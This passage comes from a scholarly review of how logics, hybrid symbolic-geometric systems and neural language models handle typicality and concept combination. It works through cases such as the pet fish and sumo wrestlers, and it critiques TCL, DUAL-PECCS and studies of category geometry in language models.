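To give T a precise meaning, they assign every individual a rank, where 0 is the most normal. T(C) then contains the members of C that have the lowest rank of any C. Lieto and Pozzato illustrate this with athletes:

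- SumoWrestler ⊑ Athlete
- T(Athlete) ⊑ Fit
- T(Athlete) ⊑ Young
- T(SumoWrestler) ⊑ ¬Fit

Many rankings satisfy these statements. Rational closure, a method that Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor published in 1992, chooses the one that gives every possible individual the lowest rank the statements allow. The ranks of athletes are then:

| Rank | Athletes |
|---|---|
| 0 | fit, young athletes who are not sumo wrestlers |
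| 1 | all other athletes who are not sumo wrestlers, and unfit sumo wrestlers |
| 2 | fit sumo wrestlers |

No sumo wrestler can have rank 0. If one did, he would be a typical athlete and so fit, but he would also be a typical sumo wrestler and so unfit.

Given only that Roberto is an athlete, a program infers that he is fit. If we add that he is a sumo wrestler, it withdraws this conclusion and infers that he is not fit, because the more specific information takes priority. Irrelevant information does not affect the conclusions. The statements do not mention baldness, so some bald athletes have rank 0, and the program infers that typical bald athletes are fit.

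The operator can also describe Pina as a typical polka-dot zebra but not a typical zebra. If ordinary zebras have rank 0 and polka-dot zebras rank 1, she belongs to T(PolkaDot ⊓ Zebra) but not to T(Zebra).

However, every concept uses the same ranking. A faintly striped apple is a better example of an apple than a boldly striped one, but a worse example of a striped apple. Both are striped apples, so whichever has the lower rank counts as both the more normal apple and the more normal striped apple. Lieto and Pozzato mention that a logic could have several rankings, but warn that this might make reasoning harder.

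Rational closure also stops exceptional concepts from inheriting typical properties unrelated to what makes them exceptional. Sumo wrestlers of rank 1 may be young or old, so the program cannot conclude that sumo wrestlers are typically young, although being unfit is no reason to doubt it. Lieto and Pozzato leave fixing this "all or nothing" behaviour to future work. The same problem affects pet fish. Typical pets are warm and typical fish are not, so no pet fish can have rank 0, and the program infers nothing about typical pet fish beyond what is true of all pets or all fish.

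### Seven properties and 128 scenarios

Lieto and Pozzato's logic, TCL (typicality-based compositional logic), adds a procedure for choosing which typical properties a combined concept inherits. Each typical property has a weight above 0.5 and up to 1, which represents how strongly someone believes it. In "pet fish", "fish" is the head, which names the kind, and "pet" is the modifier, which narrows it. They use these weights:

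| Concept | Typical property | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | not affectionate | 0.8 |
| Fish | greyish | 0.6 |
| Fish | scaly | 0.9 |
| Fish | not warm | 0.8 |
| Pet | lives out of water | 0.9 |
| Pet | affectionate | 0.8 |
| Pet | warm | 0.8 |

They also state, without exceptions, that fish live only in water.

A scenario accepts some of the seven properties for pet fish and rejects the others, so there are 2⁷ = 128 scenarios. The procedure treats the properties as independent. It finds a scenario's probability by multiplying the weight of each accepted property by 1 minus the weight of each rejected one. It then works as follows:

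1. Remove every scenario that contains a contradiction, such as "warm" with "not warm", or living out of water. This leaves 36.
2. Go through the rest from the most probable downwards, taking scenarios of equal probability together.
3. Reject a scenario as trivial if it keeps every typical property of the head.
4. Reject a scenario if it accepts a property of the modifier in place of a conflicting property of the head.
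5. Stop at the first group in which a scenario survives.

The most probable scenario accepts all seven properties and has a probability of 19.9%, but it contains contradictions. The most probable consistent group has four scenarios. One of them keeps all four properties of fish and rejects all three of pets:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00138, or 0.138%.

The procedure rejects this scenario as trivial. It rejects the other three because they make pet fish warm, affectionate or both. The next group has the same four scenarios without "greyish", and only one survives:

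0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00092, or 0.092%.

A typical pet fish is therefore scaly, not affectionate and not warm, and it lives in water.

### Why the grey disappears

This answer looks right, but it includes no property of pets, and the procedure would select the same three properties of fish if it had no information about pets. The ban on trivial scenarios forces the procedure to drop some property of fish. Dropping a property of weight p multiplies the probability by (1 − p)/p, which is 0.67 for "greyish", 0.25 for each of the two properties of weight 0.8 and 0.11 for "scaly". The procedure therefore drops "greyish", which has the lowest weight.

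TCL can fail even when other properties have higher weights than the one it should drop, contrary to Lieto and Pozzato's claim that it fails only when that property has the highest weight. If "scaly" had a weight of 0.55, the scenario without scales would have a probability of 0.069%, compared with 0.056% for the one without grey. The typical pet fish would then be grey, with no mention of scales, even though two other properties of fish still had higher weights than "greyish".

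Lieto and Pozzato's second set of weights gives "greyish" and "scaly" 0.8 each. The procedure then returns two answers, one without "greyish" and one without "scaly", each with a probability of 0.013%. They accept this because one of the two is the right answer, and they leave the choice to a person.

Lieto and Pozzato defend the ban on trivial scenarios by arguing that a new combination should contain some surprise. But the ban fits badly with rational closure, which allows the inference that bald athletes are typically fit because baldness is irrelevant to fitness. In another example, they give athletes a weight of 0.8 for being fit and 0.95 for being young. If "bald" has no typical properties of its own, the TCL procedure has to drop one of these two, and it drops "fit".

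Lieto and Pozzato say that a typical pet fish is also red, but someone has to add this property by hand. They count it as a success that adding it causes no contradiction. This shows that the logic can store an emergent property, but not that it can derive one.

The modifier contributes more to the stone lion, which gets a hard material and a greyish colour from stone and a tail from lions. Lieto and Pozzato make "stone" the head here, although they say that the head is usually the last noun. If "lion" is the head, the same procedure produces something hard and yellowish that rolls, with no tail specified. They assume that some other method identifies the head, but the result depends heavily on which noun is chosen.

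### Computing time and human judges

Lieto and Pozzato prove that reasoning in TCL is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case its running time must grow exponentially with the size of the knowledge base. The same is true of ALC, the description logic they built TCL on, so adding typicality does not move the problem into a harder complexity class. But the procedure lists every scenario and checks each one for contradictions. Thirty typical properties give more than a billion scenarios, so a practical program would need a shortcut.

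The pet fish example involved no human judges, and Lieto and Pozzato chose its weights themselves. In *TCL Logic (Typicality-based Compositional Logic)*, they list later projects that used TCL to recommend television programmes and to recommend art by combining basic emotions into complex ones. *A sensemaking system for grouping and suggesting stories from multiple affective viewpoints* (2023) describes TCL's use in museums.

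In *The Delta of Thought* (2025), Lieto, Pozzato and Stefano Zoia applied TCL to metaphors and had people judge the output. For "poverty is a disease", they made "poverty" the head and "disease" the modifier, and took the properties and weights from ConceptNet, a large database of everyday knowledge. The combined concept included "infectious", "illness" and "financial condition". Seventy people, mostly researchers and students, rated how well such lists conveyed the meaning of 630 metaphors, and the average rating was 5.99 on a scale from 1 to 10.

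That is only slightly above the middle of the scale, and the judges rated no lists from another method, so the figure does not show that TCL's way of choosing properties helps. Lieto, Pozzato and Zoia also added TCL's metaphors to an existing catalogue, and language models of the time, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then classified metaphorical sentences more accurately. Neither test compared the properties TCL treats as typical of pet fish, or of any other literal combination, with those people find typical.

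### Adding up features

Another approach puts the prototype into the definition of the concept. *A Toothful of Concepts*, by Porello, Kutz and colleagues (2019), introduced an operator called "tooth", which takes a list of features, a weight for each feature and a threshold. A thing falls under the concept if the weights of the features it has add up to at least the threshold, and a higher total makes it more typical.

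In Hampton's example of a concept that requires two features out of three, each feature has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 2. An ordinary description logic can define the same concept by listing the acceptable combinations, where ⊔ means "or":

(F₁ ⊓ F₂) ⊔ (F₁ ⊓ F₃) ⊔ (F₂ ⊓ F₃).

Porello and colleagues show that such a translation always exists, although it may be exponentially longer. Classical logic can therefore define any set of things that a prototype with a threshold picks out. But the translation loses the typicality ranking. For example, if F₁ has a weight of 1.5 instead of 1, the concept has the same members, but those with F₁ and F₂ are now more typical than those with F₂ and F₃.

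Righetti, Masolo and colleagues, in *Concept Combination in Weighted Logic*, use this operator to turn Hampton's composite prototype model into an algorithm. Their pets and fish have the following features, and both concepts have a threshold of 10:

| Weight | Fish | Pet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | lives only in water | someone cares for it |
| 3 | not warm-blooded | pretty |
| 3 | breathes through gills | lives in a house |
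| 1 | has fins | gives companionship |
| 0.9 | scaly | furry |
| 0.9 | grey | warm-blooded |

The weights for each concept add up to 11.8. Anything that lacks a feature of weight 3 can score at most 8.8, so every feature of that weight is necessary. The algorithm keeps the necessary features of both concepts, except any from the modifier that are impossible for the head, and then drops any optional feature that conflicts with them. A pet fish therefore cannot be warm-blooded or furry.

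"Grey" disappears because of an extra rule that nothing pretty with gills is grey. Another rule is that anything that lives both in water and in a house lives in an aquarium, so the program deduces that pet fish live in aquariums, which is an emergent property.

The algorithm also produces the guppy effect. Suppose a guppy has all nine features of the combined concept. If we divide each total by the highest possible total, the guppy scores 10/11.8 = 0.85 as a pet, 10.9/11.8 = 0.92 as a fish and 1 as a pet fish.

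This improves on TCL, because pets now contribute to the result and there is a stated reason why the pet fish is no longer grey. Righetti and colleagues call it "quite artificial" always to discard some feature of the head. But their own reason depends on a rule they wrote for the purpose and on the doubtful assumption that every pet is pretty. The pet fish stays grey if either is missing.

The algorithm can also account for overextension. With Righetti and colleagues' weights, boxing is a sport but not a game, and it scores 1.09 as a sport game. The algorithm allows any threshold between 1.07 and 1.37, so boxing counts as a sport game only if the threshold is near the bottom of this range.

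Adjectives cause more trouble, because if being grey is necessary for elephants, the modifier "pink" has no effect and a pink elephant is just an elephant. The algorithm also doesn't produce a real mixture for "fish vehicle". If "vehicle" is the head, the result is a vehicle that may be grey and scaly. *Asymmetric Hybrids*, by Righetti, Porello and colleagues, notes that people can make sense of such phrases, even "a tooth that is a chair", although nothing falls under both concepts. All the pet fish and sport examples use invented weights, and Righetti and colleagues did not test them on people.

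### A ranking for each concept

Sums of weights can also replace the single ranking that caused trouble with striped apples. In *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back* (2021), each concept has its own ranking and its own list of weighted typical properties. The bird Reddy has three typical properties of birds, with weights 20, 50 and 50, and scores 120. Another bird, Opus, lacks the property with weight 20 and scores 100, so Reddy is the more typical bird.

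Weights can also be negative. In *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (2022), the list for penguins adds 100 points for being a bird and subtracts 70 for flying. If flying adds points in the list for birds, one animal can be a more typical bird than another but a less typical penguin. Similarly, bold stripes can make an apple less typical of apples but more typical of striped apples.

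*Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* (2023) combines the typicality operator with degrees of membership. The typical members of C are the things with the highest degree of membership in C. This gives a new answer to the round square, a case where every formula that used only an item's two scores failed.

If a series of figures changes gradually from a circle into a square, the halfway figure might be round, a circle and a square to degree 0.5 each. Under the minimum rule, it would then be a round square to degree 0.5. No other figure in the series has a higher degree, because a rounder one is less square, so the halfway figure is a typical round square. It is also a round circle to degree 0.5, but a perfect circle is one to degree 1, so the halfway figure is not a typical round circle. The method works because it compares the figure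 with the others. But it again bases typicality on degree of membership, so a penguin would have to be less of a bird than a robin.

### Does logic rule out typicality?

Logic can accommodate typicality through the typicality operator, so Lieto, Chella and Frixione were too quick to doubt that it could. The operator has an exact meaning, applies to combined concepts as easily as to simple ones, and allows something to be a typical pet fish without being a typical fish.

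It also removes much of the conflict with classification. T(Dog) ⊑ Barker describes only typical dogs, so a program can work out which concepts include which using only the statements that have no exceptions. Reliable classification therefore did not require the designers of OWL to leave out typical properties, though they could still do so to keep the language simple.

A logic that can state what is typical of a combined concept cannot necessarily derive it from what is typical of the parts. The meaning of T(Pet ⊓ Fish) depends on which things are pets, which are fish, and how normal each of them is. Without a ranking of pet fish by normality, the typical properties of pets and of fish are consistent with the typical pet fish being either red or grey. This agrees with Fodor's premise that prototypes do not compose. TCL settles the colour by dropping the weakest property of fish, and Righetti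 and colleagues settle it with a rule about pretty things with gills. Their rule is closer to what people seem to do, but writing it requires prior knowledge of pet fish.

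## Systems that pair a symbolic and a geometric representation

A logic with a typicality operator states definitions and exceptions in one language. Another approach leaves exceptions out of the logic and stores typical properties elsewhere. In 2012 Frixione and Lieto proposed a system that uses an ontology for definitions and deduction, and a store of prototypes and exemplars for categorization (deciding what kind of thing an item is).

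### Deduction first

The ontology is written in an ordinary description logic. Its entry for "dog" is vague and allows any number of legs. A separate list of weighted properties, linked to that entry, records that a typical dog has four legs and a tail. Individual dogs such as Lassie are members of the concept in the ontology and also serve as exemplars.

To categorize a new item, the system follows three steps:

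1. Try to deduce from the ontology what the item is. If this works, the answer is final and the system stops.
2. Otherwise, compare the item with the prototypes, and tentatively accept a concept if the similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. Compare it with the stored exemplars too.

Frixione and Lieto expected the first step, deduction, to fail for most everyday concepts because few of them have the sufficient conditions it needs. Most answers therefore come from the other two steps, and new information can overturn those answers. Exemplars help with atypical members. A penguin is unlike the prototype of a bird, but someone who remembers one penguin as a bird can easily classify the next one.

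Prototypes may add to what follows from the ontology but may not contradict it, so deduction stays reliable. Frixione and Lieto (2014), in *Towards an Extended Model of Conceptual Representations in Formal Ontologies*, give the example of a rose, which is typically red but doesn't have to be red to be a rose. They also suggest representing typical properties in a conceptual space, with exemplars as points in it. Whether a prototype or exemplars work better depends on the concept. A fruit-picking robot that handles thousands of similar apples needs a prototype, while exemplars are better for a concept with a few very different members.

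They borrowed from Fodor the idea that composition and typicality belong to different parts of the mind. Unlike him, they don't say which part is the concept, and they think many concepts expressed by a single word have a structure that an ontology can represent.

### Fast and slow processes

Frixione and Lieto also relied on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic, unconscious and associative mental processes (type 1) from slow, conscious ones that follow explicit rules (type 2). As Lieto and colleagues explain, psychologists first used the theory to account for errors such as the conjunction fallacy, which they attributed to type 1 processes. Recognising Fido as a dog because he barks would also be type 1, while working out where a concept belongs in a taxonomy would be type 2.

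The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh criticized the theory in 2018, arguing that there is little evidence that these features go together. For example, a skilled typist types quickly and with little effort, but on purpose. Concepts don't divide neatly either, since calling a three-sided figure a triangle applies a definition but takes no noticeable effort.

The theory also does little to determine how to build such a system. Frixione and Lieto appealed to it in a design in which deduction comes first. A year later, Ghignone, Lieto and Radicioni, in *Typicality-Based Inference by Plugging Conceptual Spaces Into Ontologies*, put typicality first because they thought this was closer to the theory.

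### The big fish that eats plankton

Ghignone and colleagues' program was a pilot that covered only animals. It handles the description "the big fish that eats plankton" as follows:

1. A person codes the description as values on the dimensions of a conceptual space, such as size and food.
2. The program measures how far these values are from each animal's prototype. The whale is nearest and the shark is second.
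3. It adds to the ontology an individual that is a whale and fits the description. A reasoning program finds a contradiction, because whales are mammals and no mammal is a fish.
4. It tries the shark instead and finds no contradiction.
5. It returns both answers: "whale", the nearest prototype, and "shark", the nearest one consistent with the ontology.

The program adds up distances across domains, as Gärdenfors proposed. But for size it compares proportions, so a python counts as similar to a viper despite being much bigger.

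The first answer matched the expected one for 25 of 27 descriptions (92.6%), and the second answer did for 26 (96.3%). The ontology alone could have identified only one of the animals. For "the animal that eats bananas", the ontology contained only the information that monkeys are omnivores, so every omnivore matched the description.

The expected answer to the plankton question was "whale", so "shark" counted as an error, the only one among the second answers. The scores therefore measure agreement with the answer people would give, even where the ontology corrects that answer. But the check helped with two other descriptions, including "the big herbivore with antlers", for which the right animal was only third on the list.

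The check depends on the quality of the ontology. Lieto, Minieri and colleagues tried several published ontologies in *A Dual Process Architecture for Ontology-based Systems*. One ontology of animals lacked the information needed to rule out the whale. With the BBC's wildlife ontology, the program rejected the whale and correctly returned the whale shark, a big fish that eats plankton. OpenCyc, a general ontology of about 230,000 concepts, wrongly classified dolphins as fish, so the program accepted "dolphin" for "an intelligent grey fish".

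With OpenCyc, the program identified the correct concept for 31 of 40 new descriptions (77.5%), compared with 26 for Google (65%) and 23 for Bing (57.5%). General search engines from 2014 are a weak baseline for answering riddles, and language models have since become far better at it. The check against OpenCyc found no contradictions in this test, so the score reflects the geometric component almost entirely. That component had trouble with abstract descriptions. It has no dimensions for describing a castle as the place where fairy-tale royalty lives, or a gift as something given for free.

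### Tigers and white tigers

*A Common-Sense Conceptual Categorization System* (Lieto, Radicioni and Rho, 2015) presents DUAL-PECCS, a larger program that automatically extracts the values from simple English sentences and stores exemplars as well as prototypes. "The big carnivore with yellow fur and black stripes" should retrieve the prototype of a tiger, and the same description with white fur should retrieve an exemplar, the white tiger.

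The program searches the exemplars first and returns one if it is similar enough to the description. Otherwise it also searches the prototypes and returns the nearest exemplar or prototype, choosing the exemplar in a tie. It then checks the result against OpenCyc. If they contradict each other, it tries the next candidate, up to a fixed number of attempts. This reverses the order that Frixione and Lieto proposed, though deduction can still overrule the other steps.

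The expected answers came from experiments in which 30 people named the concept that each description referred to. Ten people also said whether they had an exemplar or a prototype in mind, after training in which the researchers taught them the exemplars. Lieto, Radicioni and Rho (2016), in *Dual PECCS*, repeated the test with more descriptions, and the program did somewhat worse:

| Measure | Input | 90 descriptions | 112 descriptions |
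|---|---|---|---|
| Right concept | coded by hand | 95.6% | 89.3% |
| Right concept | English text | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| Right exemplar or prototype, if the concept was right | coded by hand | 86.0% | 79.0% |
| Right exemplar or prototype, if the concept was right | English text | 75.3% | 71.3% |

In the larger test with hand-coded input, the program identified 100 concepts and chose the wrong kind of representation for 21 of them, each time returning an exemplar where people had a prototype in mind. A prototype was the right choice for at most 56 of the 100, so the program got at least 37% of those wrong. For "the animal that eats bananas", it returned the roloway monkey, while people thought of a monkey. A stored monkey that eats bananas matches this description as well as the prototype does, so the program chooses the exemplar because it prefers exemplars. Psychologists have found that people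 prefer exemplars too, but this result suggests that they don't for very general descriptions.

These tests measure how often the program finds the concept that people have in mind, but not whether its distances match people's typicality ratings, which would test its prototypes more directly.

### A level between symbols and neurons

Lieto and colleagues also built DUAL-PECCS into the cognitive architecture ACT-R, a general program for modelling how the parts of a mind work together. ACT-R could already categorize by prototypes or by exemplars, but the modeller had to choose between them. In the new version, each concept is a record containing only a name and an identifier, and its prototype, exemplars and ontology entry all refer to this record. A request without the identifier starts the geometric search, and a request with it starts the consistency check. Whatever the search finds goes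 into working memory and temporarily stands for the whole category, an idea from Jesse Prinz.

The program also works in CLARION, an architecture that already separates implicit from explicit knowledge. Lieto, Radicioni and colleagues (2016) integrated it with SOAR and LIDA as well, as they explain in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Conceptual Representation and Reasoning in Cognitive Systems*. Because these architectures embody different theories of the mind, the integrations are evidence that the design is flexible, but not that people think this way.

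Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, argue that any standard model of the mind should include conceptual spaces as a level between symbols and neural networks. In some networks, for instance, each unit responds most strongly to inputs near a particular point, so one can interpret the unit as a prototype in a conceptual space. They admit that existing conceptual spaces cover far fewer concepts than the largest ontologies. Connecting conceptual spaces to ontologies is also difficult. Lieto and colleagues tried to match 27,823 OpenCyc classes automatically to WordNet, a dictionary database whose identifiers the two representations share, and succeeded with 12,723.

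### Where a new combination gets its prototype

Pairing the components lets a program deduce that whales are mammals and still guess that a big plankton-eating "fish" is a whale. Chella and colleagues make the stronger claim that conceptual spaces can reconcile compositionality with typicality. But neither component of DUAL-PECCS computes the typical properties of a new combination. The ontology can define Pet ⊓ Fish, but the definition implies only properties that all pets or all fish have. The geometric component has a prototype of a pet fish only if somebody enters one. The designers even stored the white tiger as an exemplar, although it looks like a combination of "white" and "tiger".

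The claim about conceptual spaces requires concepts to be regions that can intersect, but DUAL-PECCS stores prototypes as points. Its entry for "lion" gives one body size, one shade of beige and one savanna climate, with no ranges. Two such points do not determine the centre of an overlap. The designers could add ranges, but the program would still lack the information that pet fish live in tanks.

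The two components of DUAL-PECCS contain much of what Hampton's composite model needs. The ontology has the necessary properties and the prototypes have the typical ones. In Hampton's model, necessary properties override typical ones. However, DUAL-PECCS uses the ontology only to accept or reject a finished answer, and it has no step that merges two prototypes. TCL attempts to merge prototypes, but the way it chooses which properties to drop is questionable.

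### Neural networks as typicality statements

Instead of connecting two representations, one can interpret one as the other. Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, do this for neural networks. They start with weighted typicality statements like those about the birds Reddy and Opus, for example:

| Property | Weight for employees | Weight for students |
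|---|---|---|
| Is young | −50 | 90 |
| Has a boss | 100 | none |
| Has classes | −70 | 80 |

Suppose there are three employed students. Bob has a boss, Tom has classes, and Ann has both and is young. Their totals, which measure typicality, are:

| Person | As an employee | As a student |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | 100 | 0 |
| Tom | −70 | 80 |
| Ann | −20 | 170 |

To find the typical employed students, Giordano and Theseider Dupré combine the two rankings. One person is more typical than another overall if they are higher in one ranking and at least as high in the other. Ann is therefore more typical than Tom, but neither Ann nor Bob is more typical than the other, so both count as typical employed students. It follows that typical employed students have bosses, but not that they are young, because Bob isn't.

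By the same rule, a goldfish can be a typical pet fish even though it is a poor example of a pet and of a fish, as long as no other pet fish outranks it. As in TCL, the statements about pets and about fish do not determine whether another pet fish outranks it.

The neural networks are multilayer perceptrons, whose units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activity of units in the previous layer, using learned weights, and becomes more active as the sum increases. Giordano and Theseider Dupré treat each unit as a concept and its activity as the degree to which the current input belongs to that concept. A connection of weight w from unit D to unit C becomes the statement T(C) ⊑ D with weight w.

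The total that the unit calculates is now the same as the total that measures typicality. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (2021) gives the condition that the network has to meet. For any inputs x and y,

C(x) ≥ C(y) if and only if W(x) ≥ W(y),

where C(x) is the unit's activity for x and W(x) is the weighted total. A unit whose activity always rises with its total meets this condition automatically, so the trained network satisfies the statements that describe it.

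This makes it possible to check whether the typical members of one unit's concept fall under another's. *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* describes a proof of concept that runs such checks on trained networks using answer set programming, in which a program searches for every solution to a set of rules. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2025) combines the same kind of rules, which determine which situations are possible, with weighted typicality statements, which determine which of those situations are typical. This again separates strict from typical knowledge, but both parts are symbolic and concern propositions, not concepts.

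Translating a network into logic does not make its units meaningful. An output unit trained to detect cats has an obvious name, but a unit in a middle layer may not correspond to any human concept. The translation also equates typicality with degree of membership, although a penguin is fully a bird despite being an atypical one.

The checks also apply only to a chosen set of inputs. If these include pictures of pet fish, and the network has units for pets, fish and tanks, a check may show that typical pet fish live in tanks. That would be an emergent property, but it would come from the pictures rather than from combining the network's representations of pets and fish.

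## Typicality and combination in trained neural networks

Giordano and Theseider Dupré's method can translate a trained network into typicality statements whether or not the network's concepts resemble human ones. Researchers test for this resemblance by comparing networks with people. Some study a network's answers, and others study the intermediate vectors it computes.

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts the model so that it predicts text better, and each layer updates a word's vector using the words around it. Image models do much the same with patches of a picture. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain where the vectors come from in word2vec, an older and simpler method. For any two words i and j, it approximates

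log(P_ij / (P_i · P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability that the words occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word. The value is high for words that occur together more often than chance would predict. Word2vec gives such words vectors that point in similar directions.

Nobody chooses the dimensions of these vectors, and they are not qualities such as size, as they are in a conceptual space. In word2vec, a single coordinate has no meaning of its own, because rotating all the vectors together would not change any distance between them. Size may still correspond to a direction that combines many coordinates.

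### Are the regions convex?

The simplest convex region is a half-space. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, tested whether properties such as "can fly" occupy half-spaces in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Xiong first used GPT-4o to label which animals, plants, foods, events and mental phenomena had which properties. For each property, Xiong then found the direction that best separated things with it from things without it, and put the boundary halfway between the two groups' averages.

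The boundaries recovered the properties of animals, plants and foods with F1 scores of 78% to 83%, and those of events and mental phenomena with 70% to 75%. F1 combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases found. Random directions scored 45% to 50%. If "bird" is the overlap of the half-spaces for its properties, its region is convex, like a Voronoi cell. Because Xiong tried only flat boundaries, the scores measure how well convex regions fit but can't establish whether another shape would fit better.

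Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested Gärdenfors's criterion more directly, by checking whether the points between two members of a class also belong to the class. Their Euclidean measure works as follows:

1. Take two inputs that the network puts in the same class, such as two photographs of cats, and record their vectors at some layer.
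2. Pick ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the vectors.
3. Feed each point through the remaining layers and count how many the network puts in the same class.

Real data may lie on a curved surface, and a straight line between two points can leave that surface. Tětková and colleagues therefore also linked each input to its ten nearest neighbours. They then found the shortest path along these links between two members of a class and counted how many of the inputs on the path belonged to that class. A crescent-shaped class can score well because the path can follow the curve.

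They applied both measures to networks that process photographs, spoken digits, wrist movements, newsgroup posts and images of blood cells. In all five domains, the classes were far more convex than randomly assigned labels would be. Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples, generally made the classes more convex.

One part of this result is true by design. The last layer gives class k the score w_k·x + b_k and picks the class with the highest score. Class k beats class j when

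(w_k − w_j)·x + (b_k − b_j) ≥ 0,

which describes a half-space, so every class is an overlap of half-spaces. Only the earlier layers could have failed the Euclidean test.

Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to be easier for the network to recognise afterwards. The correlations in the 2023 version of the study were only 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounted for about 5% of the variation between classes. When the journal version appeared, Jensen (2025) wrote in *Peeking inside AI brains* that the more convex the regions are, the better the model will learn a specialist task. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* that convexity also correlates with how closely image models match human behaviour.

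A concept's region can be convex without representing typicality. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), the categories in the final layer of a classification network tend to converge to the corners of a simplex, a shape that generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron. If every bird ended up at the same corner, the region for birds would be convex, but a penguin would be as close to its centre as a robin.

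### Polytopes and nonsense

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a geometry for whole families of concepts. They represent a feature such as being an animal by a vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state should make animal words more probable without affecting unrelated features. A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish is then a polytope, the convex hull of the vectors for its members. They also proved that a more specific concept should add something at right angles to the general one:

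v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0.

They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3, and found the predicted pattern.

The polytopes are no evidence for Gärdenfors's criterion, because the convex hull of any set of points is convex. The right angles are doubtful evidence too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the analysis with categories made of unrelated words and finds the same polytopes and right angles. They appear even when random numbers replace the trained vectors. Joy and sadness are also at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

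The explanation is that Park and colleagues first transform the word vectors in a way that makes them nearly perpendicular to one another. Suppose that a, b and c are perpendicular vectors of length 1 for three arbitrary words, and represent the "category" of all three by their average, m = (a + b + c)/3. Then m·a = 1/3 and m·m = 1/3, so

m·(a − m) = 0.

The condition holds even though the category is meaningless, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma's smaller version, their cosine is typically within about 0.02 of zero.

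Nava and Wyart give a better reason to think that these models represent hierarchies. They found that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy occur together more often, and proved that this alone should make the directions along which word vectors vary most separate broad groups, such as animals and plants. Later directions should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Both word2vec and Gemma show this order. Random vectors would not, since they contain no information about which words name animals. The hierarchy therefore seems real, but a model can acquire it from counts of which words occur together, without any special mechanism for concepts.

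### Robins, penguins and the word "bird"

Recent models can come close to people when they rate what members of a category are like. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compares models' ratings with people's for 64 general statements about categories, like "ducks lay eggs". For each statement, models estimated how likely a member of the category is to have the feature, and how likely something with the feature is to be a member. The correlation with people's ratings ranged from .38 to .85 across models for the first question and from .34 to .77 for the second. Smith and colleagues' model of "red apple" needs similar information for its votes and diagnosticities.

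How closely a model matches people depends on the task as well as the model. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), 21 models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to 14 aspects of experience and thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an expected maximum of about 0.87. When models had to produce properties, the best correlation was about 0.38, against an expected maximum of 0.97. Psychologists since Rosch and Mervis have built prototypes from properties that people list, so a prototype built from a model's lists might look quite different from one built from people's. However, the study is mainly about abstract concepts, and the gap may be smaller for concrete ones such as fruit and birds.

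*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models came closer to people's ratings of 766 words on ten dimensions, but that size explained only 16% of the variation. The five models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, are all now old.

Typicality looks much weaker inside the models. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) collected the classic ratings by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with vectors from more than 40 models. They first grouped the items by their vectors. At the models' best layers, the match between these groups and the human categories averaged about 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. To measure typicality, they then calculated the cosine between the vector for an item, such as "robin",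 and the vector for its category name, "bird". In the input layer, the correlation between these cosines and human ratings was 0.38 for BERT, a small model from 2018, and below 0.15 for most text-generating models.

The layers that separated the categories best did even worse on typicality. This fits the worry about categories that shrink to a point, since pulling a category's members together makes the category easier to tell from others but removes the differences between its members.

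Shani and colleagues conclude that language models miss the internal structure of human categories, but the fault may lie in their measure, the cosine between the vectors for an item and its category name. On the geometric account, a typical bird is close to the centre of the region for birds, but the vector for the word "bird" need not be there. That vector depends on how people use the word, and writers may have more reason to say that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. The study also excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose vectors are not public, and did not ask any model which bird was the better example. A model could answer that question as people do even if this cosine did not reflect it.

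They also argue that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. They score a way of grouping items by

complexity + β · distortion,

where β is a weight, set to 1 in their tests, and a lower total is better. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For example, splitting eight items into two groups of four costs one bit. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. Groups made from the models' vectors always scored better than human categories. But the program that made the groups was designed to keep these distances small, whereas people did not form their categories with a model's vectors in mind. The comparison therefore favours the models from the start, and it is weak evidence that human concepts are inefficient.

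### Properties of a ruper

People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are less sure about whales. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, studied how language models come to make such inferences. They invented eight things with names like "ruper" and arranged them in a tree of pairs within groups of four. The members of each group shared invented properties. While the models continued their ordinary training, the researchers added sentences that stated which thing had which property but never mentioned the groups.

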